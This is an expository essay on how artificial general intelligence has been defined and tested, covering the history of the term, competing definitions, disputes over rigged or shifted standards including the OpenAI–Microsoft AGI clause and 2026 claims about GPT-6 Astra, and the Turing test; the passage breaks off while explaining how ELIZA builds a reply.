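# Tests for artificial general intelligence, and how to set a standard that is neither arbitrary nor rigged

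## What the term was coined for and what a test of it must do

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system with broad, human-like competence. In September 2026, people who build and study AI disagreed in public about whether such a system existed. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said of his company's new model GPT-6 Astra that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reported his remark alongside the doubts of two Australian researchers. There was no agreed test to settle the question, partly because the people who introduced the term did not need one.

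### Where the term came from

The best-known AI systems of the 1990s were narrow, meaning each did one kind of task. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could only play chess. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* still cites Deep Blue as a machine that outperforms every human in a single domain, along with AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes.

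The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" also dates from 1997. Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland used the phrase in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud was worried about arms races and wanted a name for machines that could take over from people throughout a war economy. They would rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need a human mind. He added that they need not be conscious or resemble a brain, as long as they could replace human brains in jobs such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle.

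The phrase did not spread from there. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, describes how his circle arrived at it separately. Around 2002 he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Goertzel thought their working title, "Real AI", was too controversial, so he emailed friends to ask for alternatives. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel did not love the term, but he used it for the book's title and began using it everywhere. He heard about Gubrud's paper only some years later. He had decided against "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil favoured, because its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly insulting to the builders of systems like Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the claim that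 machines that behave as if they have minds really have them.

The term began as a contrast with narrower work in AI. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* (2024), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as a reaction by people who thought their colleagues, busy with single games, had lost sight of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everyone else in the field, and points out that the supposedly frivolous work on games later helped advance machine intelligence. On either account, the term could draw this contrast without a precise threshold. Deep Blue clearly did not qualify, and in 2002 no system came close enough to make people ask exactly where the threshold was.

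The meaning has since changed. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), distinguishes how many kinds of task a system can handle from how well it handles them, which people now tend to treat as one. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models, programs that learn from text to predict the next word, were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google therefore thinks that AGI arrived with them, and he complains that many people who say "AGI" today mean something far above the human level. Goertzel always expected machines to pass that level and calls it "an arbitrary point". Meanwhile, robots kept failing at physical tasks such as doing laundry and turning doorknobs, and according to Mitchell, common definitions of AGI narrowed to cognitive tasks, and then to what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection.

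### Five definitions and one imagined system

Imagine a system called Clerk that works only through a computer. It does better work than the average employee in nearly every desk job, and it can run for a week without supervision. Its makers trained it on an enormous record of office work and must retrain it before it can learn anything new. It needs a hundred thousand practice hands to learn a newly invented card game, while a child needs five. It also can't reliably identify the gaps in its knowledge.

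The table checks Clerk against five short definitions. The wordings come from Scientific American and *agi (disambiguation)*, a jasmi.news essay on the history of the term. Legg and his co-author Marcus Hutter were defining intelligence in general, as was François Chollet, who designs the ARC puzzles for testing AI.

| Definition from | What it covers | Is Clerk AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | Yes, if desk jobs make up most valuable work |
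| Legg and Hutter | "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" | No verdict: Clerk has a good deal of this ability, and the definition has no cut-off |
| Chollet | "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given the system's prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise | No: Clerk needs far too much practice |
| DeepMind researchers | Grades from "Emerging" to "Superhuman" AGI, for performance on a wide range of nonphysical tasks that include learning new skills | A high grade if doing well on most tasks is enough, and possibly none if learning is compulsory |
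| Goertzel and Pennachin | "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control", with the ability to solve varied problems and learn to solve unforeseen ones | No: Clerk lacks the self-understanding and learns poorly |

Five people could agree on every fact about Clerk and still give these different answers. They divide most sharply over whether to judge a system by what it can do when tested or by how it came to be able to do it. Clerk is impressive when tested, but Chollet would attribute that to its training on office work and would want to see how it does at the card game.

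Even the "yes" in the top row depends on how one counts "most", which the charter leaves open. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* divides the charter's wording into two conditions, broad ability across kinds of work and enough autonomy to do it without a person directing every step. Clerk meets the second condition, but whether it meets the first depends on the method of counting. Suppose desk jobs in some country pay 60 per cent of all wages but take up 45 per cent of working hours. Clerk then does most of the country's valuable work by wages but less than half by hours.

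Forecasts also depend heavily on definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models drafted and staff checked, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Definitions don't explain all of that 69-year gap, since full automation also requires employers to adopt the machines. The report also notes that framing the question differently, with the definition held fixed, can shift estimates by ten to fifteen years. Even a common definition would not end the argument, because Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training still reach very different conclusions from the same data.

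### From concept to threshold

A verdict on Clerk, or on any real system, depends on a chain of choices like the one behind a driving licence. The chain starts with a concept, the competent driver. The criterion is a stated condition for counting as one, for instance being able to drive alone on public roads without endangering others. The test is the procedure that shows whether a candidate meets the criterion, such as a forty-minute drive with an examiner in the passenger seat. The threshold is the result that counts as a pass, such as no dangerous mistakes and only a few small ones.

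A criterion can misrepresent a concept by leaving out part of it or adding something foreign to it. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, makes this complaint about OpenAI's charter in Information Age. She says that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that the charter's criterion ranks productivity above care, responsibility and ethical judgement. A defender could answer that economic value is a reasonable threshold for general intelligence because paid work is so varied that anything able to do most of it must have broad ability. That seems a fair answer for people, who mostly had to learn their jobs from limited experience, but it is weaker for Clerk, which does the work but can hardly learn a card game.

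OpenAI has also described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". Johnson asks which humans this means, what the systems must be smarter at, under what conditions, and with what tools and memory. The description can't be tested until someone answers these questions.

The usual problem in turning a criterion into a test is a bad proxy. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for the ability one cares about, as a bar exam score is for the ability to practise law. Mitchell, quoted in Scientific American, says such exams are less informative about machines than about people because they do not distinguish a system that repeats its training data from one that can learn and adapt, and because a machine that scores well may be unable to do other things that a person with the same score can do. The exam works for people because those who remember the material also tend to understand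 it, whereas a program may have read thousands of near-copies of the questions.

This step is harder for general intelligence than for driving. An examiner can watch a fair sample of ordinary driving in forty minutes, but sampling general intelligence the same way would require a list of everything it should be able to do, and nobody has one. For this reason, Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales suspects there will never be a single test for AGI. If he is right, the best available evidence will be a collection of tests, and somebody will have to decide which tests to include and how to combine the results.

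Setting a threshold requires choosing a human comparator, the person or group the system is measured against, and that choice can reverse the result. A program that translates Portuguese contracts passably beats a random adult in Norway, who probably reads no Portuguese, but loses to a professional translator. Someone who demands that a system match the best person at every task has set a threshold that no human could pass. The phrase "human level" doesn't specify which comparator to use. Even DeepMind's careful grading scheme leaves much open. It defines "emerging" AGI as equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human over a wide range of tasks, but Scientific American notes that the researchers didn't specify the tasks, how many of them separate a general system from a narrow one, or how to establish the human skill levels for comparison. Meredith Ringel Morris, the lead author, calls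 the choice of tasks an active area of research.

People also go wrong when they reason from a test result back to the concept. Johnson says that a high benchmark score can establish strong performance on that benchmark but cannot by itself show that a system belongs to a different category of intelligence, which seems right. She also says that she does not believe Astra has achieved AGI, because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her reason supports her if she means that nobody has shown Astra to be AGI, but not if she means that Astra is not AGI, since nobody can show that without a stable definition either.

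### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a pass for a system that lacks the ability being tested, such as a program that passes the bar exam because it has stored the answers. A false negative is a fail for a system that has the ability. For example, under the coffee test, often attributed to Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine counts as AGI once it can enter a stranger's home and make a pot of coffee. A system that could run a hospital's whole administration but had no arms would fail this test.

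Whether that failure is an error depends on the criterion for general intelligence. Anyone who thinks it includes handling objects will say that the coffee test gave the right result for the hospital system. People therefore can't settle whether a test is too easy or too hard until they have said what it is supposed to detect. Even then, raising the pass mark to exclude more systems that lack the ability will usually exclude more that have it.

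### What a usable test needs

For a test to settle a disagreement, its designers have to state the criterion, so that critics can dispute it openly and separately from the result. They also have to state which humans the system is compared with, for the reasons that the Portuguese contracts illustrate. Before anyone runs the test, the designers should be able to describe a performance that would pass and one that would fail, and neither outcome should already be certain.

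A small example meets all of these conditions. The criterion is that Clerk can audit a company's books at least as accurately as an experienced accountant. The examiners give Clerk and fifty accountants, each with five years in the job, the same hundred sets of accounts with known errors planted in them. Clerk passes if it misses fewer errors than the median accountant. Before the test, nobody knows the outcome, and both sides can say what they will accept. The test covers only auditing, and it could measure even that poorly if the planted errors are of a kind that real companies never make. A clearly stated test can still be a bad one, but the clarity lets other people find out what is wrong with it.

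The alternative is fairly common. In jasmi.news, the writer asks a friend what AGI is, and he tells her, "We'll know AGI when we see it." Two people who hold that view can disagree about whether Clerk is AGI or an office program, and neither has any evidence to offer the other.

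## What makes a standard arbitrary, rigged or unfairly moved

People who object to a standard for AGI tend to say that it is arbitrary, that someone rigged it, or that someone moved it after seeing a result. A standard can have any one of these faults without the others.

Suppose an examiner lists 200 desk jobs and announces that a system counts as AGI if it does 137 of them as well as the average employee. If she can't say why she chose 137 over 120 or 150, the pass mark is arbitrary. The mark would be rigged if the makers of Clerk, the imaginary office system, set it at 137 after testing Clerk on the whole list and seeing it do 137 jobs. Or suppose a rival company accepts 137 before anyone tests Clerk, then says general intelligence starts at 160 after Clerk does 140 jobs. The rival has moved the standard unfairly unless it has a reason for the change that it would have accepted before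 seeing the result.

A standard is arbitrary if nobody can give a reason for preferring it to similar standards. It is rigged if somebody chose it because of the verdict it would give. Somebody moves a standard unfairly if they change it after a result without a reason they would have accepted beforehand.

Each accusation needs its own evidence. To show that a standard is arbitrary, a critic has to examine the reasons for it, regardless of who proposed it. To show that it is rigged, a critic has to examine the person who chose it. Clerk's makers might search for any test that Clerk would pass and happen to find an excellent one, in which case people should keep the test even though they should distrust the makers. To show that someone moved the goalposts, a critic needs a record of the standard they held earlier. A company that had always said 160 hasn't moved the goalposts, even if 160 is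 wrong.

People often call a standard rigged on evidence that supports a different complaint. In *The Five Stages of AGI Grief*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accuses Blaise Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig of fitting a definition of AGI to whatever AI systems could already do in 2023. His evidence is that the models of the time still invented facts when they wrote biographies and made illegal moves at chess. If so, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were wrong about what the models could do, but it doesn't follow that they chose their definition so that the models would meet it. If the models failed to meet it, that counts against the charge of rigging, because a definition fitted to their abilities would be one they met.

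People can also rig a standard so that no machine can ever pass. For example, they can require "real understanding" but refuse to describe any behaviour that would show it.

### Thresholds on a continuum

Abilities come in degrees, so wherever an examiner sets a threshold, some systems that pass will hardly differ from some that fail. That alone doesn't make the threshold arbitrary. A hospital that defines a fever as 38 °C or higher has no medical reason to prefer that figure to 37.9, but it has good reasons to prefer it to 36 or 41. It also needs an exact figure so that nurses on different shifts treat the same patient alike. Whether a threshold is arbitrary depends on the reasons for choosing it over alternatives that would change the verdict in cases people care about.

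An examiner can check whether an arbitrary threshold matters by moving it and seeing whether the verdict changes. If a system does 190 of the 200 jobs in a test, it passes whether the threshold is 120, 137 or 150, and nobody needs to defend the exact number. If it does 140, it passes at 120 and 137 but fails at 150. The verdict then depends on a choice the examiner can't justify, and she would do better to report the score and leave out the word AGI.

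Some standards have no exact threshold. In 2023 Marcus defined AGI as any intelligence that is "flexible and general" and whose resourcefulness and reliability are at least "comparable to" those of people. He says that Goertzel and Legg both accepted this wording at the time. Nobody can say exactly how reliable "comparable" is, so two fair-minded people could disagree about a borderline system. But each part of the definition is there for a clear reason. Deep Blue lacked flexibility, for instance, and a system that discusses every subject but gets half of it wrong isn't competent.

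A precise standard can still be arbitrary. The phrase "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter presumably means more than half. Marcus recalls, without being certain, that OpenAI once suggested 80 per cent. A system that could do two-thirds of the work would be AGI under the first threshold but not the second, and nothing about general intelligence makes either threshold more correct.

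Goertzel's complaint that the human level is itself "an arbitrary point" is harder to answer. He is right that machines need not stop improving there. But it makes sense to measure them against people, because people are the only example of general intelligence that everyone accepts. This justifies using the human range as the standard, but that range is wide, and it doesn't justify choosing any particular level within it.

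### When money depended on the word

For several years OpenAI had a large financial interest in an easy standard for AGI, and Microsoft in a hard one. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) traced the wording of their agreement from 2019 onwards in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. Microsoft invested in OpenAI and received commercial rights to its technology, but under one clause it would lose those rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could originally decide when that had happened, and Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion, reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early.

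As Willison points out, a contract that depends on AGI needs something more concrete than the charter's definition. In December 2024 the news site The Information reported a more specific definition, citing documents OpenAI had given investors. In the summary Willison quotes, the companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. Willison and Marcus both took this to mean that profit alone defined AGI, and Marcus called the definition absurd because the iPhone would have met it long ago.

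The iPhone probably wouldn't have met the agreement's standard. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the same report differently, saying that a system had to outperform humans at most commercially valuable work and also generate the returns. The words "only when" in Willison's version also make the profit necessary while allowing for other conditions. The companies had not disclosed the agreement, so the only source for its exact wording is The Information's reporting.

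The $100 billion figure was roughly the most that the early investors could receive, and they had an obvious reason to want their money before Microsoft's rights lapsed. The figure was therefore not arbitrary, but the reason for it concerned when a business arrangement should end. A machine with every ability of a human mind would have failed the test if it could not earn enough, and The Decoder notes that OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029. The profit condition therefore favoured a late verdict, which suited Microsoft. Negotiators routinely choose contract terms for their effects, and doing so isn't dishonest, but it would be rigging to take the same term out of the contract and offer it as a test of intelligence.

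The companies later changed both the judge and the stakes:

| Date | What depended on AGI | How the parties would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology | OpenAI would decide |
| 2023 agreement, as reported in 2024 | The same rights | Better than humans at most valuable work, plus the ability to generate about $100 billion for early investors |
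| 28 October 2025 | OpenAI's revenue share to Microsoft, Microsoft's exclusive rights, and its access to confidential research methods | OpenAI would declare AGI and an independent expert panel would verify it |
| 27 April 2026 | Nothing in the terms that OpenAI published | Fixed dates replaced the trigger |

The panel was a real improvement, because OpenAI could no longer be the only judge of a claim from which it would profit. OpenAI (2025) also said that Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including any models built after AGI, so less depended on the verdict than before. But the revenue share would still last only until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to research methods would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI's announcement included no criterion for the panel to use. Independent judges can prevent a company from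 bending a standard in its favour, but without a standard to apply, the panel might well have ended up arguing about the same definitions as everyone else.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for judging it were unchanged. Two months later OpenAI (2026) announced a changed arrangement, under which Microsoft's licence would be non-exclusive and run through 2032, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison says that, as far as he can tell, this phrase means the end of the AGI clause. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but his reading seems right, since a payment that doesn't depend on technical progress can't depend on AGI.

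None of this shows that either company rigged a definition. Both had a motive, and OpenAI had the opportunity before the panel was introduced, but OpenAI never declared AGI, so whether it would have rigged the definition was never tested. The companies eventually wrote dates into the contract and no longer needed to decide whether AGI had been achieved.

### The claims of September 2026

The clause was gone by the time OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Huxiu's commentary *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026) describes a press briefing on 3 September at which Greg Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era. When one of them asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman said the term no longer had anything to do with the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a spiritual concept, connected with the company's mission.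 In another interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that "AGI has arrived".

According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold. Other people at OpenAI gave different answers at about the same time. Huxiu reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive, told TIME that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but that before the end of 2026 it would have an internal system he would call AGI. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80 per cent of the way there. These three may have agreed about everything Astra could do, but without a definition nobody outside the company can tell, and it is hard to know what Chen's figure measures.

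Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use, and OpenAI sells the model, so both men had an interest in people believing them. Brockman's interest was smaller than it would have been a year earlier, because declaring AGI could no longer release OpenAI from its obligations to Microsoft. Neither man offered a standard, so it would be wrong to call their claims rigged. Marcus lists this as a separate manoeuvre, in which people write at length about AGI without committing to a definition. It is arguably worse than rigging, because critics can examine a rigged standard and find where it is lenient.

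The AGI Society, which runs a conference and a journal on the subject, responded by comparing Astra with tests that researchers had already proposed, from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950 to a list of ten tasks by Marcus and Miles Brundage. This is a sensible way to avoid rigging, since people who wrote a test before Astra existed could not have fitted it to Astra's scores. But someone could still rig the choice among old tests, because Astra looks closer to AGI on the ARC puzzles, on which it did very well, than on a test that requires a body. The Society also found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed abilities.

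Its comparison includes a useful warning against crediting Astra with another model's proof. Within days of the two claims, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. The company said a more capable internal model had produced the proof, and Astra had then helped to formalise and check it.

Huxiu's commentary has the opposite bias. It argues that the dispute over whether AGI has arrived shows that it has not, because a system that had really crossed the threshold would have ended the dispute. By this rule, a single stubborn critic could keep any system from qualifying. Biologists disagree about whether viruses are alive, but their disagreement does not show that viruses are not. The commentary's better point is that the people who define AGI are largely the people trying to build it. It concedes that they are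 also among the best qualified to describe it, so their involvement is a reason to check their definitions carefully, not to reject them.

### Did the critics move the goalposts?

Some people in the field think that the claims of 2026 came years late. They argue that GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, was already AGI, and that those who deny it have moved the goalposts. The argument has five premises:

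1. AI researchers adopted the term "AGI" to distinguish their work from narrow AI, and their usage should settle what it means. People who worry about catastrophe have no right to reserve it for machines that could kill everyone.
2. GPT-4 is not narrow.
3. On most tasks that a person can receive and complete as text, GPT-4 does at least as well as a randomly chosen person who speaks the language.
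4. In 2014 a reasonable person could have been content to call such a system human-level AGI.
5. The failures that critics point to, such as an inability to write a coherent series of novels or carry out a large engineering project, are failures that most humans share.

It follows that a person who would have accepted GPT-4 in 2014, and who refuses to accept it now, has moved the goalposts.

GPT-4 is plainly not narrow, and the history of the term "AGI" supports the claim that researchers introduced it to make a contrast with narrow systems. But a system can be broader than Deep Blue and still fall well short of human breadth, so GPT-4's breadth only partly supports calling it AGI. METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, notes that the DeepMind researchers' framework classes similar systems, ChatGPT and Gemini, as "Emerging AGI", its lowest grade.

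The conclusion depends most heavily on what people would have accepted in 2014. People's memories of this are unreliable, particularly if they have since formed a strong opinion, and the written record doesn't help much because early definitions were mostly too vague for any system to pass or fail. Goertzel and Pennachin admitted in their 2007 book that "general intelligence" was not a fully well-defined term, and their requirement of "a reasonable degree of self-understanding" gives an examiner little to test. Legg and Hutter's definition has no cut-off for passing.

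Not all early definitions were vague, but the clear ones were very demanding. In 2005 the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson wrote that human-level AI would mean that machines could do most of the tasks that people perform for pay. He wanted researchers to aim at systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs that humans can learn. GPT-4 could not do that. Nor could it meet Gubrud's 1997 definition, which hardly anyone had read. That definition, which METR quotes, required a system to be usable in nearly any industrial or military operation.

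So there was no clear and widely held standard that GPT-4 met and critics then withdrew, which means the field as a whole didn't move the goalposts. But anyone who said in 2014 that a broad system with the text skills of an ordinary person would be enough ought to concede that GPT-4 qualifies or explain why it doesn't. Someone who had only a loose idea of AGI in 2014, and decided after seeing GPT-4 that it had always meant "can learn any job", hasn't moved a standard, because they had no definite one to move. They may still have rigged the standard if they chose that reading because GPT-4 would fail it.

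Another reply to the argument is that "AGI" should name the point at which AI can drive open-ended technological progress by itself, since that ability made humans so important. This may well be the more useful concept. But people who had previously used "AGI" for something weaker would cause less confusion if they gave the new concept a new name, such as "transformative AI", and admitted that machines had reached the old milestone.

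Dates also matter when critics accuse AI companies of moving the goalposts in the other direction. Marcus recalls that in February 2023 OpenAI described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and he presents the charter's economic definition as part of the "mission creep" since then. But Willison dates the charter to April 2018, so OpenAI can't have retreated to it from a phrase it used five years later. Economic definitions weren't new either, as Nilsson's shows. Marcus has a better objection to the criterion itself, which is that companies could automate every job with a separate specialised program and never build a general system.

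### When it is fair to change a test

Chess is the usual example of a standard that people dropped as soon as a machine met it. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, chess had been a proxy for thinking but suddenly became less important in discussions of intelligence when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argues that when machines acquire an ability that had seemed uniquely human, people reclassify it as merely mechanical so that humans can remain special.

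There was a good reason to drop chess as a test, even if Hofstadter is right about the motive. People had used it as a proxy because humans who play it well can usually do many other things that require thought. Deep Blue could do none of them, so the proxy had failed. In 2003, a short program scored above the human average on some IQ tests, which discredited those tests as measures of machines in the same way. These reasons would have been acceptable in advance. If someone in 1990 had described a machine that could beat the world chess champion but couldn't play draughts, most people would probably have said that it lacked general intelligence.

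A fair revision of a test identifies something that the old test should have detected and that the system that passed it lacks. Someone who called chess the summit of human intellect in 1996 and mere calculation in 1998 should be able to name what the machine lacked. If their only reason is that a machine has now succeeded at chess, they have changed the standard to protect a conclusion.

A friend of the Scientific American writer Deni Ellis Béchard thinks AI is already humanlike, because most people in 1995 would have said so if shown today's systems. They might well have, but that would have been a first impression, formed when everyone who could converse fluently about science was a person. Their opinion after a month of using the system would be a better guide to their standard. If they changed their minds because it kept failing at things ordinary people do easily, their reasons would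 be as good as the reasons for dropping chess as a test. The friend would have a point if they changed their minds because the system couldn't write a prizewinning novel.

People sometimes also accuse a critic of moving the goalposts because they have mistaken a necessary condition for a sufficient one. Suppose a critic says that no system is AGI until it can write a good novel. When a program writes one, she can fairly ask for something further, because she never said that a good novel would be enough. (If she also predicted that no machine would ever write a good novel, she was wrong about that and should admit it.) But if she said that only a general intelligence could write a good novel, she must either call the program AGI or explain why the novel was a bad proxy.

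### Checks that both sides can apply

The chess case suggests asking whether a reason for a standard would have been acceptable before the result. Once the result is known, the best substitute is to ask people who haven't seen it. A researcher could show them the old standard, the new one and the reason for the change, without saying which systems pass, and ask whether the change is an improvement. A person working alone can imagine the opposite result. If Clerk had done 160 jobs, would its rival still think that general intelligence starts at 160? If the rival would have raised the pass mark again, its reason was not about the number of jobs.

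Applying the same rule to humans separates two requirements in Marcus's complaint about an inability to "play grandmaster level chess without making up illegal moves". Nearly everyone who knows the rules of chess can avoid illegal moves, so a model's failure to do so is a real shortfall. But almost nobody can play at grandmaster level, so a model that can't is no different from nearly all humans. Marcus was answering a claim about almost any information task that humans can do, and the grandmaster example is a fair reply because some humans can play at that level. It would be unfair as a condition for counting as generally intelligent.

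Critics can keep adding necessary conditions forever, so they should also name the next standard in advance and say what would be enough. Marcus does reasonably well here. He says his goalposts have not moved since 2023, and he and Brundage committed to treating success at eight of their ten tasks as strong evidence of generality. People who claim that AGI has arrived should likewise say what failure would make them withdraw the claim, which Brockman and Huang did not do. A standard named in advance may still turn out to be a bad proxy, as chess did, but its author then has to explain the change in public, and people can compare the explanation with the original commitment.

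An essay about puzzles that language models get wrong provides a hard case for this check. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* treats the failures as strong evidence that current methods won't produce AGI without new breakthroughs. Its author also announces that if later models solve all the same puzzles, this will provide no evidence in the other direction. The commitment is admirably open, but at first sight it breaks a basic rule of probability. Before a test, a person's confidence in a hypothesis must equal the average of what it will be after a pass and after a fail, weighted by the chance of each:

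P(H) = P(pass) × P(H given pass) + P(fail) × P(H given fail)

Suppose someone thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that current methods can lead to AGI, and that a model is equally likely to pass or fail a test. If a fail would reduce their confidence to 20 per cent, a pass has to raise it to 60, because the average of 20 and 60 is 40. If a pass would leave them at 40, a fail should leave them there too.

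The author's partial defence is that AI companies may read the essay and fix those particular failures. The puzzles were informative while they were unfamiliar, but a model that has been trained on them is taking an easier test. That is a good reason to ignore success on the published puzzles, and people on both sides could accept it before seeing any results. It doesn't justify ignoring success on new puzzles of the same kind, which the author could write and keep secret. If the author specifies those puzzles in advance, and says how many a model would have to solve, the author can still learn something from a pass.

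### Should most humans be able to pass?

A stronger proposal, which applies the same rule to humans, is that a test of general intelligence must be one that most people can pass. If ordinary people are generally intelligent, a test that most of them fail must require more than general intelligence. Scientific American pokes fun at the expectation that AGI should do PhD-level mathematics, write prizewinning fiction and make a fortune on the stock market. Few people could do any of these, and perhaps nobody has done all three.

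The proposal also casts doubt on some more serious criteria, including the idea that a system is AGI if it can replace workers in more than half of all jobs. No one person seems able to do that many, though this depends on how jobs are counted. A capable adult with a few weeks of training for each might manage the jobs that half of all workers hold, since so many people are cashiers, office assistants or assembly workers. The same adult would be much less likely to manage half of all distinct occupations, because that count gives cardiac surgeons the same weight as cashiers. Nilsson's wish for systems that can learn any job comes closer to meeting the condition, because it concerns the ability to learn. Most people could learn most ordinary jobs, though nobody has time to learn them all.

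To apply the condition fairly, examiners have to give people the same time and tools as the system, and the same instructions in a language they know. They also have to disregard failures that have nothing to do with intelligence, such as a blind person's failure on a puzzle made of pictures. People may still want a higher threshold for some purposes, such as planning for mass unemployment, but they should then say they are looking for something beyond ordinary human intelligence.

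The main objection to the condition is that a program could pass such a test without being generally intelligent. If nearly everyone can pass a test, its tasks must be easy for people, such as adding up a bill, describing a photograph or following a recipe. Engineers can write a separate program for each of these, and nobody would call the collection generally intelligent. As with the bar exam, a program can pass without having any of the many other abilities that a pass suggests in a person.

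This objection is right that the condition isn't sufficient. It only limits how hard a test may be for people, and a test that is easy for people can be very hard for a machine. If an examiner taught Clerk the new card game and stopped after five hands, which are enough for a child, most humans would pass the test but a system able to do most office jobs would fail. Examiners can also draw many easy tasks from a wide range, and choose them only after the makers have finished the system, so that nobody can prepare a program for each task. They should then give the same tasks to a simple program that everyone agrees is not intelligent. If that program also passes, the test is too easy, whatever proportion of humans can pass it.

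## The Turing test and the comparison with ELIZA

The best-known test of machine intelligence is a conversation, which the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. The program people most often cite against it is ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s that could keep a typed conversation going without any information about its subject. Some people use ELIZA to argue that the Turing test is worthless, others to argue that today's language models are less than they seem, and still others to argue that today's models are obviously general. These arguments have different premises, and the evidence supports some of them much better than others.

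### Turing's game and its later versions

Turing started from a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman and has to work out which is the woman, while the man tries to pass for her. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. The pass mark many people remember, fooling 30 per cent of interrogators in five minutes, comes from a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, as Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues point out in *Who are you?* (2026).

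A conversation can turn to almost any subject, so nobody has to list in advance everything a general intelligence should be able to do. Turing reasoned that if people can't tell the machine from the human, they have no grounds for calling only the human intelligent (as summarised in Jones and Bergen, 2026, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*).

In the now-standard version of the test, the interrogator talks to a person and a machine at the same time. Both claim to be human, and the interrogator has to pick the person. If interrogators can't tell them apart, they can only guess, and the machine wins half of its games. Some researchers use a simpler version with one hidden partner, which is easier for the machine because the interrogator has no real person to compare it with. In one online game of this kind, more than 1.5 million people chatted for two minutes with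 a person or a bot. Wellyanto and colleagues report that players with a bot as their partner recognised it only 60 per cent of the time.

Designers can also make the game much harder. Matthew Barnett wrote a version for the forecasting site Metaculus in which conversations last at least two hours and the judges and human witnesses are all experts on how AI systems fail. The judges do their best to expose the machine, and the humans to prove that they are human. But the pass mark is fairly low. Half the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least a fifth of the human witnesses. With five human witnesses, each of those judges must rank at least one of them below the machine, and five judges in six would do so if they ranked all six participants at random.

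Judges can also be experts in a way of life. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, describe an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a language model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) presents a version of the Turing test with several AIs and several humans.

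Wellyanto and colleagues test whether a machine can convince a person's friends that it is that person. They built a system from ten years of one author's messages. Interrogators picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, too few rounds to distinguish this result from guessing. This is an interesting test of imitation but a poor criterion for AGI, because an intelligent stranger would probably fail it.

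### How ELIZA produces a reply

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote ELIZA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1960s. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe finding an original printout in his archives and running the program again on a simulated computer of the period. ELIZA follows a script, and the famous one, DOCTOR, imitates a psychotherapist who turns the patient's statements into questions. The role was a clever choice because a therapist of this kind can seem normal while showing almost no knowledge of the world.

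Suppose someone types "I remember my first boat". Using the script that Weizenbaum published in 1966, the program works out its reply in three steps:

1. **Keyword.** The program scans the sentence for words on its list and finds "I", "remember" and "my". The script ranks "remember" highest, so the program uses the rules for that word. It also swaps the pronouns, which gives "you remember your first boat".
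2. **Decomposition rule.** One rule for "remember" looks for the words "you remember" with anything before and after them. The program uses it to cut the sentence into four parts: whatever came before (here nothing), "you", "remember", and "your first boat".
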